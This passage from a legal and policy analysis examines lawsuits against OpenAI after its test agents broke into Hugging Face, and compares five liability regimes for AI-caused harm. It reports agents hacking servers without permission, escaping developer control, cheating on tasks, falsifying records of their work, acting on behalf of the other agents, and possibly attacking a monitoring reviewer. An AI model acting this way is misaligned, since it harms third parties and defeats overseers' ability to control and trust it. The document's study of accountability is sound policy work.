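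LASST claims that the agents acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's staff or officers either knew or were wilfully blind (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also cites California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy but doesn't remove the need to prove knowledge. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's connection with the harm is much less direct than Hugging Face's. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling had been reported by early December.

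Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the break-in, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to a state court in September. On 28 September the attorney general asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that the request cites the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said it wants to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry. The request was still pending in the latest reports, from October.

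California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a more direct case on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be true, but a danger is usually easier to foresee when it is widespread.

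Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that no court had ruled by mid-November. The difficulty of counting AI agents could greatly affect the size of the penalty. The Hugging Face attack would bring a penalty of $5,000 if a judge treated it as one violation by each of the two named defendants, but $3.5 million if the judge counted each of the 700 agents separately.

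### The five answers on the same facts

The table assumes that Hugging Face wants compensation and that each proposal is already law.

| Answer | Who would answer | On what test | Who would pay | Whose behaviour would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present rules | OpenAI | Carelessness, or knowledge under the hacking laws | OpenAI | OpenAI's |
| Make them stricter | OpenAI | Whether its AI caused the harm | OpenAI or its insurer | OpenAI's and its insurer's |
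| Put duties on AI | OpenAI, for its agents' breach | Whether the agents did what the law forbids | OpenAI | OpenAI's, in how it trains agents |
| Create AI-run entities | The entity, and perhaps OpenAI | Ordinary rules, applied to the entity | The entity, then perhaps OpenAI | Perhaps the AI manager's |
| Give AI rights | The AI, and perhaps OpenAI | Whether the AI broke its duties | The AI from any savings, then perhaps OpenAI | The AI's, if it has something to lose |

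Most of the assumptions behind human-centred accountability held in this case. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, which gave them a lead to the company behind the agents. OpenAI had warning signs and the power to stop the tests, and it can almost certainly afford to compensate one hacked company. It also promised extensive changes before LASST or California sued, although publicity may have prompted that more than liability did.

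The break-in posed the biggest problem for the assumption that somebody would have a guilty mind. No human intended or ordered the attack, so it is hard to prosecute anyone for hacking. The lack of intent matters much less for compensation, since most negligent people don't intend the harm they do.

Under stricter liability, Hugging Face would not have to argue about what OpenAI should have noticed in June. The rule that Paul Ohm recommended at the Senate hearing on 30 September would make OpenAI pay even if no alarm had gone off before the attack. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, the dispute would mostly be about OpenAI's safeguards, because OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and so had reason to know that they could.

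Product liability, even in its strict form, fits the case badly because OpenAI never sold the main model, and rules about defective products mostly concern things a company has put on the market. Any legislature that wants to cover accidents like this one should make sure its rules apply to testing inside a laboratory.

The attack also looks like the kind of near miss for which Gabriel Weil would award punitive damages, because agents with the same skills could have hit a hospital or a bank. But his scheme relies on victims to sue, and Hugging Face chose not to. Penalties that a public official can claim would avoid that problem.

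A duty on AI to obey the law would solve the problem of the missing guilty mind. A court could find that the agents broke into computers knowing they had no permission, and then make OpenAI pay. The agents' written reasoning would be useful evidence. A law like Rhode Island's 2025 bill could produce the same result without making the agents legal actors.

It's harder to say whether the duty would have prevented the attack. The agents had already recognised that it was wrong. They needed training that made them act on that recognition, but OpenAI had been rewarding some of the opposite behaviour. Law-following AI is also mainly a proposal for deployed agents, and these were still being tested. An independent check on each action might have helped more. OpenAI found that an automatic reviewer, which it offers to customers but had not used in these tests, would have flagged most of the dangerous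 actions. But agents that can take over a server might also attack the reviewer, so it would have to run somewhere they couldn't reach.

AI-run entities would add little here, because OpenAI had no reason to put agents under test in charge of a company. If it had put them in charge of an Artificial Intelligence Company of the kind in Delaware's draft bill, with $50,000, Hugging Face would first have to claim against that $50,000. The break-in would have been outside the company's stated purpose, so Hugging Face might then hold OpenAI liable by proving that OpenAI had carelessly allowed it. Under the present rules, Hugging Face could claim against OpenAI directly.

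Giving the agents rights would not have produced any money either, because they had no savings. It might have changed their incentives, but the evidence is mixed. Many agents believed that a scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, but they didn't stop. OpenAI had not set up any such check. At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them.

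Salib and Goldstein could fairly reply that these agents had nothing to lose. An agent with an impossible task would fail if it was honest, so the threat of failing for cheating gave it no reason to stop. An agent with savings might have been more careful. But some agents took risks that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, to gather information for the others. Fining one copy would hardly deter such an agent. To deter them, a court would have to take something the whole group valued, and the group included agents running on two different models.

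### Where the answers come apart

Because OpenAI is a known and solvent developer, it could have to pay under all five answers, although under AI-run entities and AI rights it would pay only if the law also kept it liable. The differences between the answers would be clearer with different facts.

Suppose the main model had been open-weight, and a hobbyist had downloaded it and run the test on his own computers. Under the present rules, Hugging Face would sue the hobbyist for careless testing and would probably recover very little. Strict liability could make the developer liable, which is the best reason to want it here, but it would also discourage companies from publishing models. A duty to build law-following agents would help only until somebody removed that behavior through further training. The hobbyist would have no reason to register an AI-run entity.

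Suppose the attack came from servers rented under a false name. Neither carelessness nor strict liability would work against an operator nobody can find, though strict liability might still apply to the model's developer. A register of agents would help if server rental companies refused to deal with unregistered agents. Otherwise Hugging Face would need its own insurance or a public fund. Making the agent a legal person would let Hugging Face sue it, but Hugging Face would not recover any money.

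The proposals for AI-run entities and AI rights work better if the agent has its own money. For example, an agent with no owner might have saved $2 million from programming work and then done $3 million of damage to Hugging Face. Under the present rules, Hugging Face may have nobody to sue. If the agent were a legal person with a bank account, a court could order it to pay Hugging Face the $2 million. But seizing the money directly would recover just as much, so compensation alone doesn't justify personhood. The case for rights would depend on whether the agent behaved better because it wanted to keep its savings.

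Finally, suppose a start-up worth $50 million had run the tests and its agents had done $500 million of damage. Under the present rules or strict liability, the victims would get at most 10% of their losses. A duty on the agents would not increase that. If the start-up had put the agents in an entity with $50,000 and limited liability protected the start-up, the victims would get 0.01%. AI rights would add only whatever the agents had saved. Compulsory insurance for the full $500 million would cover all the losses, and an insurer might have refused to cover the start-up until it fixed its monitoring. For harm too large to insure, a regulator would need the power to block the test before it began.
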